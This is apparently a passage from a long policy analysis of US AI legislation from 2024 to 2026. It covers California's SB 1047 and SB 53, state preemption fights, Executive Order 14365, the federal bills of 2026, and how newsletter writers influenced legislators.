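The number is accurate as a count of bills that mention AI, but most of them would not have regulated AI companies. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), the most useful analysis, tracked the bills to the end of most legislative sessions. It counted 1,136 bills, of which states enacted 136, or 12 per cent. Only 26 of the new laws put duties on private developers or deployers. About half of the 136 dealt with deepfakes, and 19 regulated only the government's own use of AI. Others set up study groups or made other changes that were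 harmless to industry.

MultiState classed ten of the 26 laws as imposing duties on developers, and only four of those ten as broad. One of the other six is an Oregon law that bars anything other than a human from using the title "nurse". SB 53 was the only frontier AI law among the four broad ones. No algorithmic-discrimination bill modeled on Colorado's law was enacted that year.

Other organisations counted differently but reached similar conclusions:

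| Who counted | Bills in 2025 | What the count found |
|---|---|---|
| MultiState | 1,136 | 136 became law; 26 of those put duties on private companies |
| National Conference of State Legislatures | 1,033 | About 30 per cent would have put obligations on industry |
| Future of Privacy Forum | 210 that could affect private companies | 20 passed both houses, of which governors had signed 11 by September |
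| International Association of Privacy Professionals | 56 general bills on the private sector | 6 had passed by July |

The second and third rows come from *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025). Its table shows that even specialists can misdescribe these bills. It labels SB 53 and the RAISE Act as "strict liability", but neither made a developer pay for harm it had taken reasonable care to prevent. The last row comes from Consumer Federation of America (2025), which also cited Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who had noted that some of the 1,000 bills only created task forces or allocated money. It reported that Ball, too, thought only a few dozen were substantive.

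Goodwin also misread the moratorium, which would have stopped states from *enforcing* laws that regulate AI. A bill to set up a task force contains nothing to enforce against a company. The House text also exempted criminal penalties, which means many of the deepfake bills could have gone ahead.

A few laws can still matter a great deal. SB 53 applies to the largest developers wherever they are based, and a law like Colorado's in a big state would have reached thousands of employers. Companies also have to read a bill before they know it is harmless. The best argument for preemption therefore rests on what a few laws require, and the number of bills is nearly useless for judging that. Even so, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, still cited "1,200" bills in 2026 and said that the states were going in "fifty different directions". The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative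 research group, answered him with MultiState's figures.

### Ball's proposal

Ball had spent the months of the moratorium fight in the White House. In the autumn of 2025, after Newsom signed SB 53, he published a draft federal law of his own in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*. He offered the states' critics a pause, and paid for it with two permanent disclosure duties:

- Developers that spend heavily on AI research would have to disclose how they test for and reduce the most serious risks.
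- Developers of widely used language models would have to publish a "model specification", a document setting out how they intend the model to behave, with an annex on any changes for children.

In return, states could not enact AI laws on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure or mental health for three years. General laws on subjects such as consumer protection, privacy and civil rights would still apply to AI.

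The first duty was close to SB 53, which Ball acknowledged as its basis, but he measured developers by their research spending instead of the revenue California had used. His rule would cover Safe Superintelligence, which spends large sums and plans to sell nothing until it has built superintelligence. The revenue test that Hochul later accepted exempted that company from New York's main duties. On this point, Ball, who had opposed SB 1047, proposed wider coverage than the final RAISE Act.

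He also wrote of a "change of heart regarding the common law." In 2024 he had worried that SB 1047 would impose a duty of care on AI developers, when judges had mostly spared software companies from one. He now expected the common law to compensate people for actual harm, so he saw no need for new liability laws, though he thought Congress might have to modify the common law for AI in the long run.

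The weakest part of the proposal is its scope. Ball explained that the pause would apply only to laws aimed at AI developers, so states could still regulate how therapists or schools use AI. By the same logic, they could regulate how employers use it. Most of his objections to the Texas bill had been about the paperwork employers would need for each use of AI in hiring, and states could apparently have kept requiring that paperwork.

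Ball also had only a partial answer to what would replace the state laws. States that gave up their own frontier disclosure rules would get federal ones in exchange, but a state that wanted to stop chatbots from encouraging suicide would get only a document describing what the developer intended its chatbot to do. Ball meant this to be temporary while courts dealt with actual injuries, though a parent might reasonably prefer a rule prohibiting the behavior.

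Comments under the post were friendly, and one praised it for separating the two kinds of disclosure. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, made the more serious criticism. Ball cited Bullock's view that preemption works best where people already agree on the right rules, and admitted that no such agreement existed for AI. He added that it was hard to choose which state laws to displace before the country had a national policy. In his essay that November, Bullock argued that nobody could settle the division of authority over AI all at once. Ball, however, thought the same uncertainty was also a reason for states to wait.

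Thierer wanted something broader. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* (2025), he told a House subcommittee on 18 September that Congress needed to act promptly, and suggested that it could try a moratorium again or displace specific kinds of state law. According to R Street Institute's *AI laws could stifle innovation, but broad preemption would be ‘reckless’*, other experts at the hearing disagreed about broad preemption. Ball and Thierer had both opposed SB 1047 and the Colorado-style bills, but only Ball made new federal duties for developers one of his conditions for preemption.

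### The defence bill and Executive Order 14365

Shortly before Thanksgiving, Trump used social media to call for one federal standard to keep America ahead of China, as Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* (2025) reported. On 20 November congressional Republicans began a last-minute attempt to put preemption into the annual National Defense Authorization Act. When Bullock wrote about the attempt four days later, its sponsors had not published any text, so the newsletter writers could not analyse the clauses, which was what they did best. Republican leaders gave up in early December, and the defence bill went ahead without preemption.

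On 11 December, Trump signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). In its opening section, he singled out Colorado's 2024 act, claiming it might force AI models to produce false results to avoid unequal outcomes. That reading is doubtful, because the act covered only *unlawful* differences in treatment or impact.

The attorney general had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws. The task force could argue that a law unconstitutionally regulated interstate commerce, was preempted by existing federal rules, or was otherwise unlawful.

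The first argument is the legal version of the complaint that California governs the nation, and it is hard to win in court. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the farmers it affected were in other states. The second argument requires a federal rule on the same subject, and few existed for AI.

The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws. States with such laws would lose access to any broadband money left over after networks were built, as far as federal law allowed. Other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their discretionary grants. This revived Cruz's method, but without a vote in Congress. Courts generally expect Congress to state conditions on federal money clearly in advance. Congress had not mentioned AI when it created the broadband programme, so a state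 that lost money would have a good case.

Trump also told two regulatory agencies to look for ways to displace state laws, and asked his advisers to draft a federal statute. Asking for a statute amounted to admitting that the order could not displace those laws by itself. He told the advisers not to propose displacing state laws on child safety, an issue that had helped defeat the moratorium.

States continued to pass AI laws after the order, though it may have made some legislators hesitate. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later. By June 2026, both Republican-led and Democratic-led states, including Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Oregon, had restricted chatbots, according to Fortune (2026). Illinois legislators passed an AI bill almost unanimously. Its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed Trump's threat, describing the state as "pretty independent."

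### The federal bills of 2026

In March 2026 the White House published its framework for a federal law, and Blackburn released a competing draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. Thierer attacked her draft, according to the Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance*. Supporters of federal preemption thus disagreed about what should replace the state laws.

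Later proposals offered more federal regulation, and by December their sponsors had stopped asking for preemption in return:

| Proposal | Federal rules | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, June | Large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks | Three-year bar on laws "targeting the development of AI models" |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced, July | Disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | Overrides frontier laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
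| Senate negotiators' draft, September | Duty of care; government can block unsafe models | Overrides state AI laws |
| Anthropic's draft, October | Outside evaluation; a court can block a model | Overrides some frontier rules |
| SAFE AI Act, MONITOR Act and revised FRONTIER Act, December | New regulator that can block dangerous models | Stronger state laws survive |

Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* is the source for the wording of the June draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, turned the draft into the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported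 that they wanted uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state laws.

In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that went further. Its duty of care and its power to block models resembled the parts of SB 1047 that Wiener had left out of SB 53. Two days later, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and Encode wrote to the Senate's leaders to ask for a federal "floor", a minimum that states could exceed (ARI, 2026). Preemption bills usually set a ceiling, which overrides a state's stricter rule even if a company could obey both the state and federal rules. The coalition objected in particular to trading strong state laws for weaker federal standards. By then, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had come before the full House, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this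 Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

### Anthropic's draft divides the supporters of SB 1047

On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would leave state child-safety and civil-rights laws alone but override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Those last three subjects make up most of SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed a year earlier.

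Under Anthropic's draft, the federal government could block a model only by persuading a court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Anthropic took these figures from California's SB 53, which uses them to define the risks that a developer must write about. A high threshold in SB 53 means only that some risks go undescribed, but in Anthropic's draft it meant that the government could not stop the release of a model whose risks fell below it.

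In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) noted that the draft mostly treated state laws as the original FRONTIER Act did. He objected less to preemption itself than to how little Anthropic offered in exchange. Under the draft, outside evaluators would need no licence, the Commerce Department could never set standards for them, and states could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk. With the state laws preempted, only Congress could strengthen the rules. Nathan Calvin, who had defended SB 1047 against Ball in 2024 and was now at Encode, argued that the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model than it was under existing law.

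Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered that since 2024 the company had supported overriding state safety laws only in exchange for "a very strong federal standard". He promised to revise the draft so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a laboratory's ability to shut down a model. Mowshowitz (2026) went through Cimino's statement point by point in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He considered the promised changes an improvement but still unacceptable, because the proposed federal standard was not strong.

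In August 2024 Anthropic had written that SB 1047's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Mowshowitz and Calvin had supported the bill. By October 2026 they were arguing over the terms on which the federal government could preempt the state laws that followed it. Anthropic's draft was in some ways closer to Ball's 2025 proposal, which also offered a federal disclosure rule in exchange for limits on the states. But Ball's pause would have ended after three years, and he had not tried to restrict anyone's power to block a model.

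Seven weeks after the leak, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described three major proposals in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act was the mildest and contained no binding federal safety standards.

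The shift is clearest in the FRONTIER Act, which would have overridden SB 53 in its July version but not in its December version. Obernolte, who had been Trahan's main Republican partner, had not signed on to the new bill, though she said they were still talking. Only the SAFE AI Act had a Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah.

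## How newsletter analysis reached legislators, staff and governors

By the time Congress debated preemption, newsletter writers could get officials' attention. Several posts demonstrably made their way towards officials, but nobody has documented an official amending or vetoing a state bill because of one.

### From a post to an official

Newsletter writers could reach many more people if a larger blog repeated their arguments. In April 2024, Tyler Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution published *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)*, a short summary that Ball had emailed Cowen, with a link to Ball's newsletter. The post spread Ball's mistakes too, including his claim that developers had to guarantee their models' safety. Ball also wrote that the bill concerned autonomous models that cause "tens of millions in damage", when the figure was $500 million.

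In the same summary, Ball argued that developers would have to be able to shut off a user's access, which would make it nearly impossible to publish the weights of leading models. Four months later in Fortune, Fei-Fei Li made a similar claim about a "kill switch."

At the Assembly privacy committee's hearing on 18 June, Wiener said that "heavy feedback" on the bill had begun about two months earlier, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). He did not say what had started it, and the timing fits Cowen's post and the late April posts by Answer.AI and others equally well.

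Ball also wrote for other publications, including Lee's Understanding AI. In *California should rethink its broad and sloppily drafted deepfake bill*, Ball wrote there that another bill, AB 3211, might force websites to take down most of the generative models they hosted, because it barred systems without built-in watermarks. Buffy Wicks, who wrote AB 3211, also chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which decided on the August amendments to SB 1047. Her office had an obvious reason to read the article, but there is no evidence that anyone there did.

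In the Orange County Register, Ball retold his newsletter's story of the hacker and the wastewater plant. This time he wrote that the developer "might be investigated for perjury", which is easier to defend than his February claim that an honest mistake was a felony. He compared this to prosecuting Ford because a bank robber drove a Mustang. The trade group Chamber of Progress then copied the passage into its campaign page, *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, which also quoted Jeremy Howard.

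Chamber of Progress lobbied the legislature, but the passage that committee staff quoted from its letter in June made a different argument, that the bill would entrench the largest companies by treating derivative models more leniently than new ones. Two trade associations went further by quoting a Substack newsletter post in an August 2024 letter that reached the governor's staff.

A podcast offered a more direct route to legislators. In the spring of 2024, The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod* brought together Ball and Nathan Calvin, whose organisation co-sponsored SB 1047. The host, Nathan Labenz, said that Wiener's office had contacted him and told him there would be many opportunities to amend the bill. He planned to interview Wiener the following week and bring him listeners' best ideas. Wiener gave the show an interview that May, which it advertised in *OpenAI's Safety Team Exodus*.

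Calvin said on the recording that the sponsors gave technical advice and suggested wording, while Wiener and his legislative director made the final decisions. Ball was therefore raising his objections directly with someone who helped draft the bill. Neither man has named an amendment that resulted from the conversation.

Howard had the most direct contact, with the privacy committee. But the documented influence is the committee's on Howard, who corrected his June essay after hearing from it.

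### What the legislature's records name

In their analysis of SB 1047, Senate Judiciary Committee staff quoted long passages from the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause in training giant models. They also quoted the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm was sponsoring the bill. No newsletter is known to have been quoted in a similar way.

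In June, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill had generated "commentary, consternation, and misconception", and that they wanted to "set the record straight". They denied that it would create a licensing system, ban models above a computing threshold or impose exorbitant costs on startups. Some of the claims they rejected had appeared in newsletters, but they did not say whose claims they were answering.

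Two people prepared that analysis. If either had read Ball regularly, that could have mattered more than thousands of readers elsewhere, so subscriber numbers are a poor measure of a newsletter's influence on a bill.

The staff also listed the organisations that had formally registered a position. The 19 outright opponents included associations for the land-title and road-barricade industries. The loudest opponents online, Chau's Alliance for the Future, R Street, Answer.AI and Andreessen Horowitz, were not yet on the list.

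None of the newsletter writers spoke at the June hearing. The opposition's two main witnesses were Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce and a scientist from a San Diego weather-forecasting company. The scientist said that the same forecast could help a farmer save water or an arsonist choose a dry day, and that the law should punish harmful uses and not regulate the mathematics. This argument closely resembles the one about electric motors that Ng had published a few weeks earlier, but people have long defended technologies this way, and the scientist may never have read Ng.

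Wiener told the committee he had met with large and small technology companies, venture capital firms, academics and advocates, and that some of their feedback had "made its way into the bill". He gave Lawfare a similar list that summer. Either list could include a think-tank fellow who writes a newsletter. At the hearing he mentioned online writing only when complaining about "scare tactics" aimed at startups, although he had called some of the posts thoughtful in his May letter.

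Staff had not explained why the guidance rule was softened. He said it was because he wanted a "light touch", and he did not mention Ball's complaint about the rule.

### The supporters' earlier access

Some supporters reached Wiener before there was a bill to analyse. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that someone had asked his former girlfriend to explain AI risk to a state senator, and that she worked out what to say on the drive to the senator's office. A few months later, she heard that the senator had taken it to heart and was thinking about how he could help. Alexander did not claim that this one conversation explained the bill, and he noted that the New York Times had traced the idea for it to "A.I. salons" Wiener attended in San Francisco.

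Other accounts support the general chronology. *Things I Learned Making the SB 1047 Documentary*, by the film-maker Michaël Trazzi, dates Wiener's first conversations about AI safety to March 2023 or earlier. Wiener told Lawfare that he had been working on the bill for a year and a half, which also points to early 2023. According to Calvin, Wiener published his outline in September 2023 and then asked the future sponsors to help him develop it.

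The two sides used newsletters differently because they had different access to the bill. People in the AI safety movement had spoken to Wiener privately and then helped write the text. Most opponents first saw it when it was published, and a quick public post was then one of the few ways to object. Mowshowitz and Alexander wrote mainly to defend a bill whose structure their allies had already settled. Those allies could also have passed on their suggested amendments, which makes any influence the two writers had harder to detect.

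### Ball's government job

In April 2025 Ball became a senior adviser on AI at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, as MeriTalk's *OSTP Taps Dean Ball as Senior AI, Emerging Tech Advisor* reported. Trump had ordered an AI Action Plan, a report setting out federal policy, and the office led the drafting, though it has no formal power over other agencies. In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, Ball said he "held the pen" for most of the process. Agencies sent comments that often conflicted, and the person drafting the plan decided between them.

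Ball's newsletter probably made him known, and FedScoop's *OSTP taps policy scholar Dean Ball as AI, emerging tech advisor* drew on it when reporting his appointment. An event organiser wrote in Tethics & Chill's *After America's AI Action Plan* that he "essentially wrote his way into the White House", but he had also worked at two established research institutions. Revolving Door Project's *Dean Ball*, a critical watchdog profile, credits the appointment to Michael Kratsios, the head of OSTP. Kratsios is a former board member of the Foundation for American Innovation, which Ball returned to after leaving government.

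Ball's job also limited him. He told Statecraft that the administration's personnel staff tested whether candidates could predict the president's position on questions the president had never discussed with them. The plan is therefore weak evidence of what Ball would have written on his own. Revolving Door Project describes the plan as pushing against state AI laws, which fits both Ball's earlier views and the administration's.

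Dean Ball left the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy on 11 August 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Dean Ball Departs OSTP, Returns to FAI*. In June 2026 he told Axios that he would lead a new team at OpenAI working on the company's policy and internal governance (*AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, 2026). A month later a senior Pentagon official attacked his views on regulation, according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026), so having worked for the administration did not guarantee that officials there would be receptive to his views.

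### A scale of evidence

The best evidence of influence would be a statement from an official naming a post and explaining what it changed. A participant's account is weaker, because people misremember and may exaggerate their own role. Matching wording can show that a text reached an official, as with the eight words that Newsom's veto message shared with Lofgren's letter, but an official may borrow a phrase to justify a decision already made. Timing is the weakest evidence, because dozens of people were making the same objections in the spring of 2024.

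The table ranks the main cases from the strongest evidence to the weakest. Anthropic's letter is there for comparison.

| Case | Best evidence | Reached officials? | Changed a state bill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's July 2024 letter | A sponsor's public account, and closely matching amendments | Yes | Yes, in several places |
| Marcus's 2025 letter against the federal moratorium | State legislators signed it | Yes | It concerned a federal bill, and other causes explain the Senate vote |
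| Howard on releasing and deploying models | His own note about contact with the committee | Yes | Not on his main point |
| Substack post quoted by two trade associations | The associations' letter | They sent it to Newsom's office | No; Newsom did not use the phrase |
| Ball on the Texas bill | A reader's unconfirmed report of a senator's reply | Probably | Unknown; the senator never voted on it |
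| Mowshowitz's 25 per cent rule for derivatives | Matching content | Unknown | Possibly; others proposed it too |
| Ball on the performance test and compulsory guidance | Matching content and timing | Unknown | Possibly |
| Cowen's publication of Ball's summary | Timing | Unknown | Unknown |

The evidence that newsletters influenced legislation is weaker than the evidence that Anthropic did. This may be partly because Anthropic sent a formal letter to a committee chair, and a sponsor later discussed it in public. If a staff member had deleted a clause after reading Ball's newsletter, there would probably be no record of the connection.

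In the summer of 2024, a reader commenting on Hyperdimensional told Ball that the amendments had met all his concerns, "possibly because of your efforts here". Ball agreed that the bill was much better but did not take credit. He also wrote that he expected another round of edits, perhaps the next day, after "some promising discussion". He was evidently hearing about the negotiations before new text appeared, though that does not mean anyone was consulting him.

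### Companies, trade groups and members of Congress

Trade groups opposed SB 1047 without prompting from newsletters. CalChamber was already fighting the bill in committee on 2 April, before the surge of online criticism, where it argued that AI safety was a matter for the federal government. Assembly staff quoted its letter when explaining two of the June amendments. OpenAI paid one lobbying firm $107,750 in 2024 for work on AI legislation that included SB 1047, according to Revolving Door Project. Companies could also pressure one another. Trazzi reports that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, disliked the bill's customer checks for computing clusters, while safety-minded employees at Anthropic wanted to support it.

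Trazzi, like Hashim and Lovely, traced several of the opponents' talking points from Andreessen Horowitz to Li, members of Congress and Pelosi. It is unclear where these arguments began, because Ball had made similar ones about open models months earlier. Andreessen Horowitz could have taken them from him, or its lawyers could have come up with them by reading the bill.

Besides Andreessen Horowitz's investment in Li's startup, Trazzi lists other possible conflicts of interest. Lofgren's daughter worked on Google's legal team, and Pelosi owned a stake in Nvidia. These are reasons to examine closely what each of them said, but they don't show that any of them was insincere. Trazzi also has a side, and *Finishing The SB-1047 Documentary*, his appeal for money to complete the film, includes the line "Regulation shouldn't be written in blood." Even so, he reports that many founders he met at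 a party celebrating the veto were genuinely worried about open-source AI.

Lobbyists used arguments from the opponents' newsletters, as documents from Chamber of Progress and the two trade associations show. Supporters' newsletters more often described pressure from elsewhere, as when Transformer wrote that Newsom had "buckled under industry pressure". Most likely, newsletters helped make the spring 2024 criticism louder and more specific, and Wiener responded to the criticism as a whole. Newsletters mattered less by August, when companies and members of Congress were negotiating with his office or writing to the governor directly.

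After the veto, ideas had a more official route, through the public comments that Newsom's expert group invited on its draft report.

### Arguments about money

Each side suspected the other's funding. Critics of the bills' opponents pointed to technology money behind free-market think tanks. Revolving Door Project, for example, ties the Foundation for American Innovation to Peter Thiel and Elon Musk. But the foundation opposed SB 1047 and Musk endorsed it, so the tie to Musk doesn't indicate the foundation's position on the bill.

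Opponents in turn accused Dan Hendrycks of having a financial interest in the bill because he held a stake in Gray Swan, an AI safety company. He gave up the stake. Alexander first wrote that Hendrycks had given away about $20 million in shares, then corrected himself. The Gray Swan stake was worth far less, and the $20 million was equity in Musk's xAI that Hendrycks said he had turned down.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has had connections to both camps. Its page *Dean Ball* lists Ball as an adviser. METR's policy director, Chris Painter, answered technical questions at Wiener's side during the June 2024 hearing but took no position on the bill.

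Ball's job at OpenAI drew the most obvious suspicion because the company, like Ball, had opposed SB 1047 and favours federal preemption. He took the job two years after his posts on the bill, so it cannot have paid for them. He was already arguing against the bill in February 2024, six months before OpenAI opposed it, which is evidence that he was not shaping his argument to please a future employer.

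## 2024 to 2026, how the forecasts compare with events

Some of the best-known forecasts in the SB 1047 debate were about AI models, training costs or politics, and can be compared directly with events since 2024. The closest evidence for judging forecasts about the bill's effects is California's experience with the less strict SB 53 and how share prices moved while Newsom was deciding whether to sign SB 1047.

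### An exodus from California

CalChamber's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* (2024) publicised an Encina Advisors analysis on 21 August, a week before the Assembly vote. The analysis predicted that if SB 1047 passed, substantial parts of California's AI industry would "cease operations or move out of the state". That spring, Chau had written in From the New World that the bill would "devastate California's lead in AI research", and Chamber of Progress warned that it would encourage technology companies "to flee the state". In August, Mowshowitz called the claim about startups "obvious nonsense" and offered to bet against it.

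A fair test would be whether more AI companies closed or left after a frontier law took effect than would have anyway. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and there is no sign of companies leaving in large numbers. California companies had raised about $366 billion in venture capital by 20 August, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Fuel California's Record-Setting Investment Surge* (2026). That was almost double the state's previous annual record and more than three times what the other 49 states raised together. OpenAI and Anthropic took at least half of it, but the rest of California still raised more than the other 49 states combined.

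Offices show where companies expect to put their staff. *SF office leasing activity rides AI wave to near 30-year high* (The Real Deal, 2026) credited AI startups with much of San Francisco's recovery. *AI is now nearly half of US tech office demand* (Dina, 2026) reported that in July one district of the city accounted for a quarter of the office space AI companies were seeking in the United States. Those figures come from VTS, which sells software to landlords, and they count space companies are seeking, not leases they have signed.

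Some evidence points the other way. Texas overtook California in 2026 as the state with the most Fortune 500 headquarters, 57 to 56 (Altus, 2026, *California loses Fortune 500 crown to Texas as billionaire tax threat looms*). But the Fortune 500 ranks companies of every kind by revenue, so this is weak evidence about AI. Sataua (2026), in *California wants to tax billionaires*, interviewed a 23-year-old founder from Ohio who blamed a proposed wealth tax, not an AI law, for calling off his move to San Francisco.

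SB 53 is a weak test of the predictions about SB 1047. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) pointed out that SB 53 requires companies to explain their practices, not to prove that those practices work. The law requires no audits and adds no liability. A company that left California would still be covered if it kept selling to Californians. Investment was also so large that a law could have driven away a few dozen startups without a noticeable change in the totals. The evidence rules out a collapse under SB 53, but it doesn't show what SB 1047's duty of care and yearly audits would have done.

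The broader forecast, that state regulation would end the US lead, has not come true either. The strongest models available in December 2026 were still American. Chinese developers did take the lead in open-weight models, but in 2025, before any state frontier law was in force.

### The market test

Mowshowitz forecast in May 2024 that SB 1047 would have "zero or minimal impact" on most of California's AI industry. In his August guide he was a little more careful, and expected it to slow frontier models at first by "a small non-zero amount". Testing these forecasts properly would require accounts from companies that had to comply, and there are none.

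After the veto, Zvi Mowshowitz proposed share prices as a substitute, since investors who feared the bill should have welcomed news that made it less likely to become law. His main evidence was that technology shares did not visibly move on 17 September 2024, when Newsom's remarks cut the bill's odds on Polymarket from 46 to 20 per cent.

Alexander ran a second version in Astral Codex Ten. Prediction markets gave the bill a 33 per cent chance the day before the veto. On the next trading day, Nvidia, the chipmaker TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about 0.5 per cent on average, as did the Nasdaq index.

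The size of the effect to look for is roughly Δ*p* × *D*, where Δ*p* is the fall in the bill's chances and *D* is the share of a company's value that the bill would have destroyed:

| Damage if the bill became law (*D*) | Expected rise on 17 September (Δ*p* = 26 points) | Expected rise after the veto (Δ*p* = 33 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| 20% | 5.2% | 6.6% |

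Nvidia's shares often moved by 3 per cent in a day in 2024 for no obvious reason, so only damage of something like 20 per cent would have stood out on its chart alone. Alexander's method is more sensitive because averaging several companies and subtracting the market's movement removes some of the noise. If that comparison normally varies by about 1 per cent a day (an illustrative figure), it could have detected damage of perhaps 6 per cent. The test is therefore good evidence against "devastate", but it does little to show that the damage was "zero".

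Some opponents replied that investors had already priced in the veto. Ball thought the veto had been obvious since Newsom's remarks and that the prediction markets were wrong. Mowshowitz answered that people who were certain of a veto could have made easy money by betting on it. He also argued that if Newsom's remarks had settled the matter, the shares should have risen that day. The second argument is persuasive if investors were paying attention to the bill.

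Alexander also compared the veto with California's vote to let Uber keep treating its drivers as contractors, after which Uber's shares rose by 35 per cent. This shows that a single state's law can move a share price. But Uber's whole business depended on the outcome, and Californians voted on the day of the 2020 presidential election, so other news was moving the shares too. Mowshowitz acknowledged that investors were worried on the weekend of the veto about damage at Spruce Pine, a source of quartz for the chip industry, and that this could have hidden a small rise in share prices.

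Even with perfect data, two further problems would remain. First, OpenAI and Anthropic, which the bill would have affected most, had no publicly traded shares, and Google and Microsoft might have gained from rules that slowed their challengers. Mowshowitz therefore relied on Nvidia, which sells chips to nearly everyone. Second, Newsom promised more AI regulation in his veto message, so the veto did not remove the prospect of another bill.

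### A worse bill next time

Supporters of SB 1047 had warned the industry that it would regret defeating the bill. In August 2024 Mowshowitz called it "by far the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get". After the veto Samuel Hammond predicted that opponents "will regret not accepting the narrow approach", and that California's next attempt would be a "SAG-AFTRA bill from hell", a reference to the actors' union, which had backed SB 1047. Alexander said it was a common view among supporters that "anti-tech socialists" would design the next offer.

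Ball agreed that worse bills were possible. He suggested breaking SB 1047 into smaller pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protection or transparency, and bet that "something sensible would emerge" from serious work on any one of them. Alexander doubted it, because he thought supporters had already weakened the bill a great deal and its opponents had ignored the concessions.

Judged against the bills that followed, Ball's forecast did best in 2025. SB 53 consisted mainly of two elements he had forecast, transparency and whistleblower protection. It was less strict than SB 1047 on nearly every point, and Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that legislators weakened it after industry lobbying. Alexander was partly right about the opponents. Andreessen Horowitz objected again, but Ball came to support SB 53.

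The picture changed in 2026. On 6 July Illinois became the third state with a frontier law and the first to require a yearly independent audit, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The audit duty does not begin until 1 January 2028, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) noted, and the rest of the act closely follows SB 53. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reported fierce lobbying against it, though not by Anthropic or OpenAI. (It also repeated the California committee staff's mistake about an audit requirement in the RAISE Act.)

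Even so, the enacted laws remain mild. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, found that all three focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, and called mandatory transparency "the right starting point".

The proposals in Congress are another matter. On 19 November Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced what became the SAFE AI Act, and a discussion draft followed within about two weeks. It goes well beyond SB 1047:

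| Subject | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | SAFE AI Act draft (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Yearly audit by a private auditor | None | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Safety standard | Reasonable care | The company's own framework | Standards set by the government |
| Stopping a release | Attorney general asks a court | No power | Commerce secretary can block it |
| Liability | Damages for failing to take reasonable care | None added | Developers liable for a model's unintended actions against third parties |
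| Pace of development | No limit | No limit | Government can cap the growth of capabilities |

The measure in the last row has no precedent in the 2024 bills. Hashim and colleagues read it as allowing the government to effectively ban fully automated AI research. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would create the kind of licensing system that Wiener ruled out in May 2024.

The warning was wrong about the next bill but looks much better two years later, although none of the federal proposals is law. It is less clear that the veto caused those proposals. In its September letter to the Senate, ARI's coalition based its demand for binding standards on that summer's "wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and on whistleblowers' accounts, which would probably have led to calls for stricter law whether or not California had SB 1047. Mowshowitz had also allowed for the possibility that incidents would affect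 legislation. He wrote after the veto that particular incidents might change Newsom's incentives, and in August that a law passed in response to a disaster would be far harsher than SB 1047.

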